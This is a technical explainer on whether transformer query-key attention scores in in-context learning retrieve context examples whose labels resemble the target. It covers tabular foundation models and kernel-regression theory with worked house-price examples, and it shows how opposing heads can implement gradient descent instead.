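# Query-key similarity as a retrieval signal in in-context learning, and how to test whether it tracks target similarity

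## How transformers predict from labelled examples, and what the retrieval reading claims

In-context learning means predicting the label of a new case from labelled examples in a model's input, without changing the model's weights. The models that do this are transformers, neural networks built around attention, an operation that lets the internal vector for one part of the input take in information from other parts. A large language model learns in context when its prompt holds a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one. Tabular foundation models do the same with tables. A developer pretrains the transformer once on many tables, and it then predicts for a new table in a single pass through the network, without training on the new data. However, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that every prediction needs a pass over the whole context, and that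 the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of rows.

Take three house sales and a fourth house that has not sold yet.

| House | Floor area (m²) | Distance to station (km) | Price (tens of thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2.0 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 2.5 | 12 |
| C | 150 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Test | 65 | 1.9 | ? |

The three sold houses are the context examples, each with features $x_i$ (floor area and distance) and a label $y_i$ (the price). The fourth house is the test example, and its price is the target. Linear regression would fit coefficients to the three sales and apply them to the fourth house. A pretrained transformer takes in all four rows together and outputs a price without updating its weights.

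How the model gets from the rows to the price is much less obvious. One account, retrieval, is that the model scores each sold house for similarity to the test house and averages the known prices, weighted by those scores. Each score is the dot product of a query vector computed from the test house and a key vector computed from the sold house. The retrieval reading is appealing because attention contains a step that looks just like a weighted average. But the formula doesn't show whether that step produces the prediction, or whether the scores are high for the houses whose prices are close to the test house's true price.

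### Attention, one step at a time

Xia, He and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification*, describe a stripped-down tabular model with one layer, one attention head and none of the normalisation or shortcut connections of a real network. Each sold house becomes a vector $u_i = (x_i, y_i)$ that holds its features and its price. The test house becomes $u_* = (x_*, 0)$, with a zero where the price should go. Three matrices, which pretraining has fixed, project these vectors into new ones:

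$$q = W_Q u_*, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i .$$

The query vector $q$ represents the test house in the comparison, and the key vector $k_i$ represents a sold house. The value vector $v_i$ carries what that sold house contributes to the result. Because the matrices differ, the features that determine how well two houses match can differ from the features passed to the result.

The query-key score of a house is the dot product of its key vector with the query vector, divided by the square root of the number of entries $d$ in each:

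$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Suppose $d$ is 4, the query vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the key vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) for house A, (1, 1, 0, 0) for B and (1, −1, 1, −1) for C. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

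A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one, and attention adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the model of Xia and colleagues, a small final network converts the output vector $o$ into a prediction. If each value vector held only the price and the final network returned the weighted average unchanged, the prediction would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 12 + 0.09 × 30, or about 12.3, which is roughly $123,000.

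Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger because they add up more terms. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets this, and it affects the prediction because the softmax depends on the absolute gaps between scores. Without the division, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, the weights about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the prediction about 10.6. The three houses are ranked the same either way, so the order of the scores alone does not determine the prediction. Equal scores would give each house a third of the weight and return the plain mean, 17.3. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same test example.

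A real transformer repeats the operation many times. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and feed-forward networks transform the vectors between rounds of attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) reports that TabPFNv2, the second version of a widely used tabular model, has 12 layers with six heads each for attention across rows. The model runs this attention separately for each column stream, so a single pair of houses has 72 query-key scores per stream. After the first layer, the projections act on vectors that already mix in information from other rows and columns, rather than on raw rows. A statement such as "house A has a high query-key score" is therefore incomplete unless it names a layer and a head.

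### The older formula

Weighted averages of known labels are much older than transformers. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) traces the idea behind attention to an estimator that Nadaraya and Watson proposed in 1964. For a test example with features $x_*$, Nadaraya-Watson regression, or kernel regression, predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \frac{K(x_*, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x_*, x_j)}\, y_i ,$$

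where the kernel $K$ is a similarity function that the statistician chooses, often a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two sets of features. Attention, written out in one line, is

$$o = \sum_i \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}\, v_i ,$$

and the terms pair off.

| Role | Kernel regression | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| The case to predict | features $x_*$ | query vector $q$ |
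| A known case | features $x_i$ | key vector $k_i$ |
| Similarity before normalising | $K(x_*, x_i)$ | $\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$ |
| Share of the average | normalised kernel | attention weight $\alpha_i$ |
| What the average combines | label $y_i$ | value vector $v_i$ |
| Result | the prediction | a vector for later layers to process |

The two formulas are identical if the query and key vectors depend only on the features, the value vector is the label, and no later step changes the average. Attention is then kernel regression with $\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$ as its kernel. Xia and colleagues say only that the two are similar, and they are right to be cautious, because a trained model can break every one of those conditions. In their simplified model, the key vector is computed from $u_i$, which includes the price. Changing the recorded price of house A can therefore change the weight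 on house A, which cannot happen in kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The value vector also mixes features with price.

Even where the conditions hold, the kernel differs from a classical one. *Supervised learning pays attention* (Craig and Tibshirani, 2025) contrasts the classical method's plain geometric distance with attention's similarity, which is learned using the responses. A learned similarity can ignore a column that is irrelevant to price. It can also be asymmetric, whereas a distance is always symmetric. In the paper's example sentence about a boy called Harvey, "he" may attend strongly to "Harvey" while "Harvey" attends more to "played". A tabular foundation model's matrices come from pretraining on other tables, so anything specific to the prices in this table has to enter through the vectors during the forward pass.

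### How tables and prompts enter the model

Tabular models differ in what they turn into a vector. The first TabPFN gave each row one vector, and version 2 gave each cell its own, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a later technical report from the model's developer, Prior Labs. TabPFNv2 alternates between attention across rows within a column and attention across columns within a row. Mitra uses the same kind of grid of cells, with a separate slot for each row's label and no encoding of position, so the order of the columns makes no difference. TabICL first compresses each row into a single vector, then runs attention between rows. TabPFN-3 adopted this design and its successor kept it, as Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports. In TabPFN, a mask lets test rows attend only to labelled rows, according to *MultiModalPFN* (2026), so the prediction for one unsold house does not depend on which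 other unsold houses are in the batch.

Where a model adds the label matters for the retrieval reading because it determines whether key vectors can contain label information. TabICLv2 adds label information to the cells of the labelled rows and again before the row-level layers. Published descriptions of TabPFNv2 differ. Biloš and colleagues describe its labels as mixed into the feature vectors, whereas *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) counts $d+1$ vectors for a training row with $d$ features, which leaves one for the label. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) supports the second description, since it tracks a separate label vector through the layers of the models that have attention between features, including TabPFNv2. In either case, attention within a row can carry the label into the feature vectors of a sold house, and from there into its keys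 in later layers.

A language model receives the same sales as text, perhaps as lines of the form "60 m², 2.0 km from the station: 10", with the last line ending after the colon. The text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a table, and each house occupies several tokens, so the architecture does not define a single key vector for house A. Craig and Tibshirani assume one vector per example in their exposition, but anyone who studies a real prompt has to choose a token, and the token that holds the label is a natural candidate. In the usual language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vector at a house's price can therefore contain information about that house's features, but the vectors at its features cannot contain information about the price. Similarly, an example late in the prompt can draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. Rezaei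 Balef and colleagues also point to a difference in training. Language models learn from real text and can store facts such as the link between "Paris" and "France", so a correct answer may not depend on the examples in the prompt at all. Tabular models typically learn from synthetic tables, which contain no such facts.

### Four claims in one

The retrieval reading is really a bundle of four claims, and each can be false while others are true.

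1. (Ranking) The query-key scores order the context examples by some kind of similarity to the test example.
2. (Tracking) That similarity follows the targets, so that examples with higher scores have labels closer to the true target.
3. (Averaging) An average of the context labels under the attention weights reproduces the model's prediction.
4. (Dependence) The prediction depends causally on those weights, so that overwriting them changes it.

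Ranking is the weakest of these claims. Scores that sort houses by floor area satisfy it even in a town where price depends only on distance to the station, although tracking fails there. Averaging and tracking can also hold without each other, because averaging concerns the model's output while tracking concerns the true price. If the model predicts 12.3 for a test house that sells for 29, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 still reproduce that prediction perfectly, even though it is far from the sale price.

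An average computed from a head's attention weights can match the model's prediction even when the prediction doesn't depend on that head. Suppose one head gives houses A, B and C the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the model computes the price by another route in other layers. An investigator who averages the known prices using that head's weights may get 12.3, the same as the model's prediction, and wrongly conclude that the head produced it. Overwriting the weights would reveal the error because the output would not change, so interventions are needed as well as numerical comparisons.

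Conversely, a model's predictions can depend on its attention weights without being an attention-weighted average of the context labels, as in TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues tried to reproduce the predictions of three tabular models on 49 classification datasets with a vote in which each context example's attention weight counts towards its own class. For TabICLv2, the vote's accuracy was 0.47, against 0.864 for the model itself. Yet forcing attention to be uniform in all twelve of the model's row-level layers lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points. A prototype readout does reproduce the model's classifications, with an accuracy of 0.854. It averages the final vectors of the context examples in each class and assigns the test example to the class with the nearest average. In TabPFNv2, which is about as accurate as TabICLv2, the evidence supports both label averaging and dependence on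 the weights. The vote at layer 9 had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities, and making attention uniform in that layer alone cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about what one gets by always predicting the most common class.

A model can also be built to average labels, so that no test is needed to show that it does. The last stage of Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 classifier averages the context labels, weighting them by softmaxed query-key scores. Whether those scores track target similarity still has to be tested, because the design doesn't guarantee that examples with the right labels get higher scores.

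### Similar in what respect

Ranking and tracking both involve similarity, a word with at least four meanings that the house sales example can distinguish. Suppose again that the test house sells for 29, this time because it has a large garden that isn't recorded in any column.

Input similarity is closeness in the raw features. By that measure the nearest sale is house A, which is 5 m² smaller than the test house and 100 metres further from the station. Target similarity is closeness between a context label and the true target, which makes house C the nearest, with its sale price of 30. For classes, target similarity usually has just two values, same label or different label. Prediction similarity is closeness between the model's own outputs. If we hide the price of each sold house in turn and have the model predict it from the rest, it might give 10.9 for A, 12.4 for B and 24 for C. Its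 prediction for the test house was 12.3, so the nearest house would be B. Representation similarity is closeness between the model's internal vectors, and it depends on the layer. The test house might be nearest to A in an early layer, where the vectors still resemble the raw features, and nearest to B in a late layer, where they are closer to the output.

Target similarity is the most demanding of the four, as the garden illustrates. Nothing in the table connects the test house to C, so a model could give C the highest score only by luck. A low correlation between scores and target similarity may therefore be due to information missing from the table, even if the model uses the table as well as possible. Prediction similarity avoids this problem, but it cannot show that the scores favour correct labels, because it is based on the model's predictions whether or not they are correct.

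The query-key score is not identical to any of these, and in TabPFNv2 even the plausible substitutes diverge substantially. Biloš and colleagues classified test examples by their nearest neighbours among the model's final-layer vectors, and the results matched the model's predictions only about half the time. Nearest neighbours in the raw features matched considerably more often. The best predictor they found for the attention pattern at layer 9 was the distance between representations one layer earlier, which explained about 48% of the variance.

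## Theory in which attention averages the labels of similar examples

A query-key score can be high because the query and key vectors lie near each other, or just because one of them is long. Expanding the squared distance between the two vectors and rearranging separates these effects:

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k\rVert^2\right).$$

The softmax exponentiates each score, which turns the sum into a product:

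$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k_i\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right).$$

The factor with the query's length is the same for every context example, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. The factor with the distance is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that peaks when the key equals the query. The factor with the key's length does not cancel, and it favors or penalizes each context example by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the test example. Here are the numbers for the three sold houses, whose query vector was (1, 1, 1, 1).

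| House | $\lVert q-k\rVert^2$ | Gaussian factor | $\lVert k\rVert^2$ | Key-length factor | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.72 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.61 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.24 |
| C | 8 | 0.14 | 4 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

With the Gaussian factor alone, the weights would be 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so house B loses weight because its key is short. Key length can also reverse a ranking. A fourth house with the key (2, 2, 2, 2) would get about seven times the weight of house A, even though A's key is identical to the query.

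Some networks rescale all queries and keys to a common length, which removes the problem. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, point out that softmax attention is then exactly Nadaraya-Watson regression with a Gaussian kernel, with keys as the features and value vectors as the labels. Without the rescaling, the lengths also affect the kernel's width. Doubling the query's length doubles every score, which sharpens the weights even though the query's own factor cancels.

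The distance in this formula is also unusual because it is between a query and a key rather than between two houses. If both vectors depend only on the features, the dot product is $x_i^\top M x_*$ with $M = W_K^\top W_Q$. Swapping the two houses can change this value unless $M$ is symmetric, which separate projections don't guarantee. Suppose the query projection keeps only the first of two features and the key projection keeps only the second. A test house (1, 0) then has a dot product of 1 with a context house (0, 1), but the dot product is 0 if their roles are reversed. An exact copy of the test house (1, 0) in the context also gets 0, so it ranks below a house that differs from the test house in both features.

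### When similar examples are enough, and when they are not needed

Suppose each label is $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $f$ gives the true target and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Take any weights $w_i$ that are positive, sum to one and do not depend on the noise. Because they sum to one, $f(x_*)$ equals $\sum_i w_i f(x_*)$, and the error of the average splits in two:

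$$\sum_i w_i y_i - f(x_*) = \sum_i w_i\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_*)\bigr) + \sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The mismatch term, which contains $f(x_i)-f(x_*)$, comes from averaging examples whose targets differ from the one to predict. The noise term has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which ranges from $\sigma^2/n$ when $n$ examples share the weight equally to $\sigma^2$ when one example has all of it. Concentrating the weight on a few examples with similar targets therefore reduces the mismatch but increases the noise variance.

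The mismatch can never exceed $\sum_i w_i\,|f(x_i)-f(x_*)|$, the weighted average gap between the examples' targets and the true one. If the weights track target similarity, this gap is small, and so is the mismatch. But the converse fails, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Two examples with labels 0 and 20 and equal weights predict a target of 10 exactly, although each label is 10 away. Add a third example labelled 10 and set the weights to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The prediction is still 10, and now the only example with the right label has the lowest weight. So an accurate label average is not evidence of tracking, even when the averaging itself is beyond doubt. (Regression with signed weights relies on cancellation even more heavily.)

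This kind of cancellation is common when neighbours lie on both sides of the test example. Suppose houses of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 m² sold for 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. For a test house of 85 m², the plain average of the nearest four prices is 17, which is what the trend implies, though none of those houses sold for 17. At the edge of the data, the neighbours all lie on one side. A test house of 55 m² should sell for 11, but the nearest two prices average 13, and no weighted average with positive weights can be below 12.

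Statisticians call this boundary bias, and Zuo and colleagues use it to argue that softmax attention is a suboptimal regressor. With $p$ features and a target that changes steeply towards the edge, they prove that the squared error of a local average falls no faster than $n^{-3/(p+3)}$. Fitting a sloped line to the neighbours, rather than a constant, achieves a rate of $n^{-4/(p+4)}$. With two features, a thousandfold increase in examples would cut the error by a factor of about 63 at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one. They call the bias irreducible, which seems too strong, since by their own bounds it shrinks as examples accumulate. A single straight line fitted to all the data does worse than either method when the true relation is curved, because its error never falls to zero.

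### The width of the neighbourhood

If a wider neighbourhood increases mismatch but reduces noise, some width must balance them best. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, prove that pretraining can find this width. Their model is a single softmax attention head in which the scores depend only on the features and the value vector is the label. The head averages labels by construction, so the theorem assumes the averaging claim. Pretraining learns only the matrix $M$.

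They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in $f$ per unit of distance between inputs. In the simplest case, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the functions are linear, or consist of two linear pieces that meet at a kink. The $M$ that minimises the expected squared error is then a number $w$ times the identity matrix, and a larger $w$ means a narrower neighbourhood. All keys have the same length on a sphere, so pretraining amounts to choosing the width of a Gaussian kernel. For the kinked functions, and for noise within a broad range, the optimal $w$ satisfies, up to constants,

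$$\Lambda^{1/(p+2)} \le |w| \le \Lambda^{2/(p+2)}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Steeper functions and more examples therefore narrow the neighbourhood, and noisier labels widen it. If every pretraining function is constant, the best $M$ is zero and the model takes a plain mean of the labels. In simulations, $M$ grew during training as these bounds imply.

A mismatch in steepness did more damage than a mismatch in the type of function. A head pretrained on linear functions with $L = 1$ could predict cosine functions with $L = 1$, but heads pretrained on cosine functions with $L$ of 0.1 or 10 could not. The softmax is what lets a head adapt to steepness, because without it, multiplying $M$ by a constant rescales all the weights equally and doesn't change the width of the neighbourhood.

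Collins and colleagues also prove that if the labels in every pretraining task depend on the same few directions in feature space, the optimal $M$ removes all other directions from the similarity. The proof is for linear functions, and it assumes a symmetric $M$ of limited size and either noiseless labels or only two context examples.

In this model, the scores do not depend on the labels in the context. They rank examples by input similarity, which tracks target similarity only because nearby inputs tend to have nearby targets when $f$ is smooth. This holds on average over the pretraining tasks, but it can fail in any given table. A head with one fixed $M$ uses the same similarity measure in every town, so it cannot track prices well both in towns where floor area determines them and in towns where distance to the station does.

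Pretraining also fixes the width $w$, although the optimal $w$ grows with the number of rows $n$. A model given ten times as many rows still uses the same $w$. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) analyzes the consequences for the family of networks that includes TabPFN. It treats the pretrained network as a predictor with fixed settings and splits its error into variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one sample of the data to another, and bias, which is how far the average prediction is from the truth.

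For a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights, Nagler proves that the random part of the prediction shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of examples $n$, whatever the network learned in pretraining, because no single example receives a large share of the attention when $n$ is large. The bias can vanish over a rich class of possible datasets only if the predictor becomes local, meaning that almost any relabelling of the examples outside a shrinking neighbourhood of the test example would, in the limit, leave the prediction unchanged.

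Softmax attention with fixed matrices cannot become local in this sense. Suppose the scores of nearby examples exceed those of distant ones by 2, so each nearby example has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight. If 1% of the examples are nearby, they receive only about 7% of the total weight, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. Nagler compares this with a smoother that averages all labels within a fixed radius. More data makes the average more stable, but the bias disappears only if the radius shrinks as the amount of data grows.

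Nagler checked the prediction on the original TabPFN, whose pretraining datasets had at most 1,023 rows. Across 500 simulated datasets with five features, the variance fell at the expected rate of $1/n$. The bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows, before reaching zero. When he gave the model only the nearest neighbours of each test example (his formula gives 22 at $n = 1000$), the bias kept falling past that point, but the variance was slightly higher.

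The simulation fits the theorem well, although TabPFN has many layers and the proof covers only one. Nagler thinks the findings probably carry over, because extra layers don't change the basic mechanism. He also says that multiple heads and the layers after them could make the remaining bias small. The locality requirement depends on the class of datasets being rich. If the true relation is always linear, a predictor can use distant examples and still have no bias.

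### Nearest neighbours and exact kernels

As $w$ grows, the highest-scoring example takes nearly all the weight, and the model returns the label of the test example's nearest neighbour. According to Wu and Cao's *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a one-layer transformer can produce this rule. Wu and Cao prove that no one-layer transformer can correctly take a majority vote among the $K$ nearest examples on every input in a single pass when $K$ is odd, at least 3 and at most two less than the number of examples. This holds even when the distances to the test example are clearly separated.

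The reason is easiest to see with $K = 3$ and five examples whose labels are +1 or −1. The softmax divides every contribution by the same total, so the sign of the prediction depends on the contributions before that division, and each of those depends only on the example itself and the test example. Suppose examples 1, 2 and 3 are the nearest, in that order, and example 1 has the label −1 while the other two have +1. The majority is +1, so examples 2 and 3 must together outweigh example 1. If these three stay where they are and examples 4 and 5 move closer to the test example than any of them, the nearest three become 4, 5 and 1. Whenever 4 and 5 have different labels, example 1 decides the vote, so it must outweigh examples 2 and 3 together. No fixed set of weights can satisfy both requirements.

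Chain of thought, in which a model adds intermediate results to its input before it answers, removes the obstacle. At each step of Wu and Cao's construction, attention selects the nearest example not yet used. The model adds that example's label to a running total and records its position, which lowers the example's attention score at the next step. After $K$ steps, the sign of the total gives the majority vote of the $K$ nearest examples. Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent finds this solution even if training covers only the first step. The proof assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, labels that are uncorrelated with one another, and a value matrix that stays fixed during training. In their experiments with 20 examples and ten features, accuracy approached 100% for $K$ of 1, 3 and 5. Models trained to give the 3- or 5-neighbour answer directly did much worse.

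The impossibility result applies only to a single layer and a vote in which each of the $K$ neighbours counts equally, whereas kernel regression gives nearer examples more weight. It therefore does not establish a limit on tabular models. The training result does not show whether query-key similarity tracks target similarity in the ordinary sense, because its assumptions allow labels unrelated to the features. Retrieving the nearest neighbour is correct there only because Wu and Cao define the target as that neighbour's label.

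*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-layer transformer whose output exactly equals Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel. The early layers compute the squared distance from the test example to each context example, and a final softmax head uses the negative distances as scores and averages the labels. The key-length factor doesn't arise because the scores are already distances. The same weights work for any bounded function. However, the number of heads per layer grows with the number of examples times the number of features, so a table with 1,000 rows and ten columns would need about 10,000 heads per layer, compared with the six that TabPFNv2 uses for attention across rows.

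Shen and colleagues use the construction to bound the error of a trained transformer when the inputs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the feature space around it, such as the two-dimensional surface of a ball in three-dimensional space. If $f$ has bounded steepness, the labels are noiseless and there are enough pretraining tasks, the squared error falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+m)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the manifold. On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many examples halve the error. If the rate depended instead on a surrounding space of ten dimensions, the same increase would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

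This bound, however, applies only to the transformer's accuracy, not to how it predicts. The proof starts from the transformer that fits the pretraining tasks best. That transformer must fit them at least as well as the constructed one, but it could do so by a quite different method.

In a simulation, Shen and colleagues trained five-layer transformers with one head per layer on smooth functions over a sphere, then compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel of the distance between inputs. The average correlation was 0.86 with four context examples, 0.75 with eight, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32.

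Those correlations are high for a network that could have learned something else, but a correlation of 0.67 still leaves about 55% of the variance unexplained. The correlation for four examples is the highest but the least informative, because so few points often correlate by chance (the average p-value was 0.14). With four or eight examples, about 8% of the test cases showed no positive correlation. The kernel also measures input similarity, so even a perfect correlation would support only the ranking claim, and whether attention tracks target similarity would still depend on how smooth the functions are. Shen and colleagues did not overwrite the attention weights to test whether the predictions depended on them.

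They also plotted the attention scores of one last-layer head in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for five sentences, and saw a kernel-like shape in the curves. This is weak evidence because they had sorted the scores from highest to lowest, and any numbers sorted that way give a falling curve.

### Where deep pretrained models depart from the theorems

Han and colleagues prove a kernel theorem for language models, but most of the exact results here concern one attention layer or a hand-built network. Collins and colleagues identify depth as the main difficulty, because the vectors that attention compares change from layer to layer. The assumption that nearby inputs have nearby targets applies to raw features. In the later layers of a tabular model, two houses with very different raw features may have similar vectors. Whether their prices are also similar depends on what those layers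 learned, which the theorems don't cover. Trained keys can also differ in length, so the factor that drops out on the sphere may return.

The labels are probably the more important difference. The scores do not depend on the context labels in the head that Collins and colleagues analyse, the solution that Wu and Cao prove gradient descent reaches, or the network that Shen and colleagues construct. In TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 they can, because label information can enter the keys. A deep model could in principle use the labels in its early layers to infer that distance to the station determines prices in this town, then score houses by that column in its later layers. Its scores would then track targets better than any fixed input similarity could. But label information in the keys could equally be used for some other computation, in which a high score does not mean that the house sold for a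 similar price.

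## How a model can predict well when its scores do not track targets

Linear regression is a familiar computation in which a high score need not mean a similar label. Take the rule $y = 2x$, with context examples at −1, 0 and 1 and a test example at $x_* = 2$. The labels are −2, 0 and 2, and the target is 4. No attention-weighted average of these labels can exceed 2. Least squares has no such ceiling. For a line through the origin, it predicts

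$$\hat y = \sum_i \frac{x_i x_*}{\sum_j x_j^2}\, y_i .$$

The denominator is 2, so the weights on the labels are −1, 0 and 1. The prediction is (−1)(−2) + 0 + 2 = 4. The label −2 is the furthest from the target, yet its weight is the same size as the nearest label's, with the opposite sign.

Gradient descent can produce the same weights. One step of size $\eta$ from a slope of zero, taken to reduce half the mean squared error on the $n$ context examples, gives label $y_i$ the weight $\eta\, x_i x_*/n$. With $\eta = 1.5$, the weights are again −1, 0 and 1. Linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights without a softmax, can take this step in one layer. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the general form, in which the weight on $y_i$ is $x_*^\top W x_i / n$ and pretraining sets the matrix $W$.

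How well these dot products track target similarity depends on where the test example lies. At $x_* = 0.4$, the target is 0.8 and the nearest label is 0, but the example with that label gets a weight of exactly zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the correlation between the dot product and how close a label is to the target is about 0.85 for a test example at 1 and about 0.26 for one at 0.2. With noiseless labels, least squares predicts the target exactly in both cases.

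### Opposing heads

Softmax weights cannot be negative, so a standard transformer needs another source for the minus sign. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found one by training one-layer softmax transformers on random regression tasks with five features, 40 context examples and noisy labels. After training, two numbers were enough to describe each head. One, $\omega_h$, multiplies the dot products before the softmax, and the other, $\mu_h$, multiplies the label average that comes out:

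$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_i \operatorname{softmax}_i(\omega_h\, x_i^\top x_*)\; y_i .$$

In each head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ always had the same sign. A positive head gives more weight to examples that point the same way as the test example and adds their average label, while a negative head gives more weight to examples that point the opposite way and subtracts their average label. In the two-head model, $\omega$ settled near ±0.13 and $\mu$ near ±3.5. A model with four heads learned the same predictor, with one positive head, two that together acted as the negative head, and one that did almost nothing.

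For small $\omega$, the positive head's weight on example $i$ is roughly $\frac1n\bigl(1 + \omega(s_i - \bar s)\bigr)$, where $s_i$ is the dot product and $\bar s$ is its mean over the examples. The negative head's weight is the same with a minus sign in front of $\omega$. Subtracting the negative head's weight from the positive head's cancels the uniform part and leaves $2\omega(s_i - \bar s)/n$, which is a gradient-descent weight computed from centred features.

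In the example with $y = 2x$ and a test example at 2, a positive head with $\omega = 0.13$ gives the three examples weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and its label average is 0.34. The negative head's average is −0.34. The difference is 0.69, and a multiplier of about 5.8 scales it to the target of 4. Both attention patterns look almost flat and neither head's average is close to the target, but the prediction comes entirely from the small departures from uniform weights. Replacing every weight with $1/n$ in both heads makes the two averages cancel, so the model predicts 0 for every test example. Doing this in only one head halves the prediction to 2.

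Averaging the scores over heads is also misleading in such a model. For the normally distributed inputs above and a test example at 1, the positive head's correlation with target similarity is 0.85 and the negative head's is −0.85, so their mean is zero.

There is good evidence that the trained models approximated gradient descent in this setting. The theory of He and colleagues puts the best step size at 0.88, and the trained two-head model had an effective step of 0.89. Models with two or more heads had nearly the same error as one gradient step, and lower error than a single head. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, $\omega$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 while the effective step stayed between 0.88 and 1.01, so we can infer little about the algorithm from the size of the scores. These results cover only one-layer models and purely linear tasks.

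A single head can sometimes predict well without a minus sign, because $\mu$ rescales its average. In the example, a head with $\omega = 0.52$, the value that He and colleagues found for single heads, needs a multiplier of 3.4 to predict 4. With the same multiplier, it predicts only 5.8 for a test example at 4, where the target is 8, because its average before rescaling can't exceed 2. The pair of opposing heads predicts 7.7. This ceiling disappears with Gaussian inputs and an infinitely long context, because exponential weights shift the mean of a Gaussian by an amount proportional to the test features, and an infinite sample always contains examples far enough out. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that a softmax head in this setting makes the same predictions as a linear-attention head if the softmax head's values have no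 constant offset. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses a similar limit to compare how the two kinds of attention train.

According to *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), two heads reproduce linear attention exactly if the softmax is replaced with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$. Softmax heads can only approximate linear attention, and training does not always find the approximation. In the paper's experiments, linear attention matched the algorithm it was imitating after training on 5,000 tasks, while softmax attention levelled off early with either one or two heads.

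For classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows how successive softmax layers can each update a stored vector of coefficients by subtracting the gradient of the loss divided by the loss. For an exponential loss, which is similar to the logistic loss, that ratio is a softmax average over the context examples, with the most weight on those the coefficients fit worst. A high score then marks an example that the current coefficients get wrong, whether or not its label matches the target.

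Gradient descent and retrieval can also give the same prediction. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may classify by gradient descent with a kernel. Starting from equal probabilities for all classes, one step of this method predicts the class that wins a kernel-weighted vote. So evidence for gradient descent does not by itself count against label averaging. The two differ only when the weights can be negative or the model takes more steps.

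### Pooling first and comparing later

The same regression needs no query-key comparison if the model changes the order of operations:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_*^\top x_i)\,y_i \;=\; x_*^\top\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i x_i y_i\Bigr).$$

The left side compares each example with the test example before summing. On the right, uniform attention averages value vectors that hold the products $x_i y_i$, and a later layer multiplies the result by the test features. In the example, the products are 2, 0 and 2, with a mean of 4/3. Multiplying by $x_* = 2$ and the step size of 1.5 gives 4 again, although all the scores are equal. An earlier feed-forward network has to form the products, because the value projection is linear and cannot multiply a feature by a label. The answer still depends on the similarity between examples, but that similarity does not appear in any head's attention scores.

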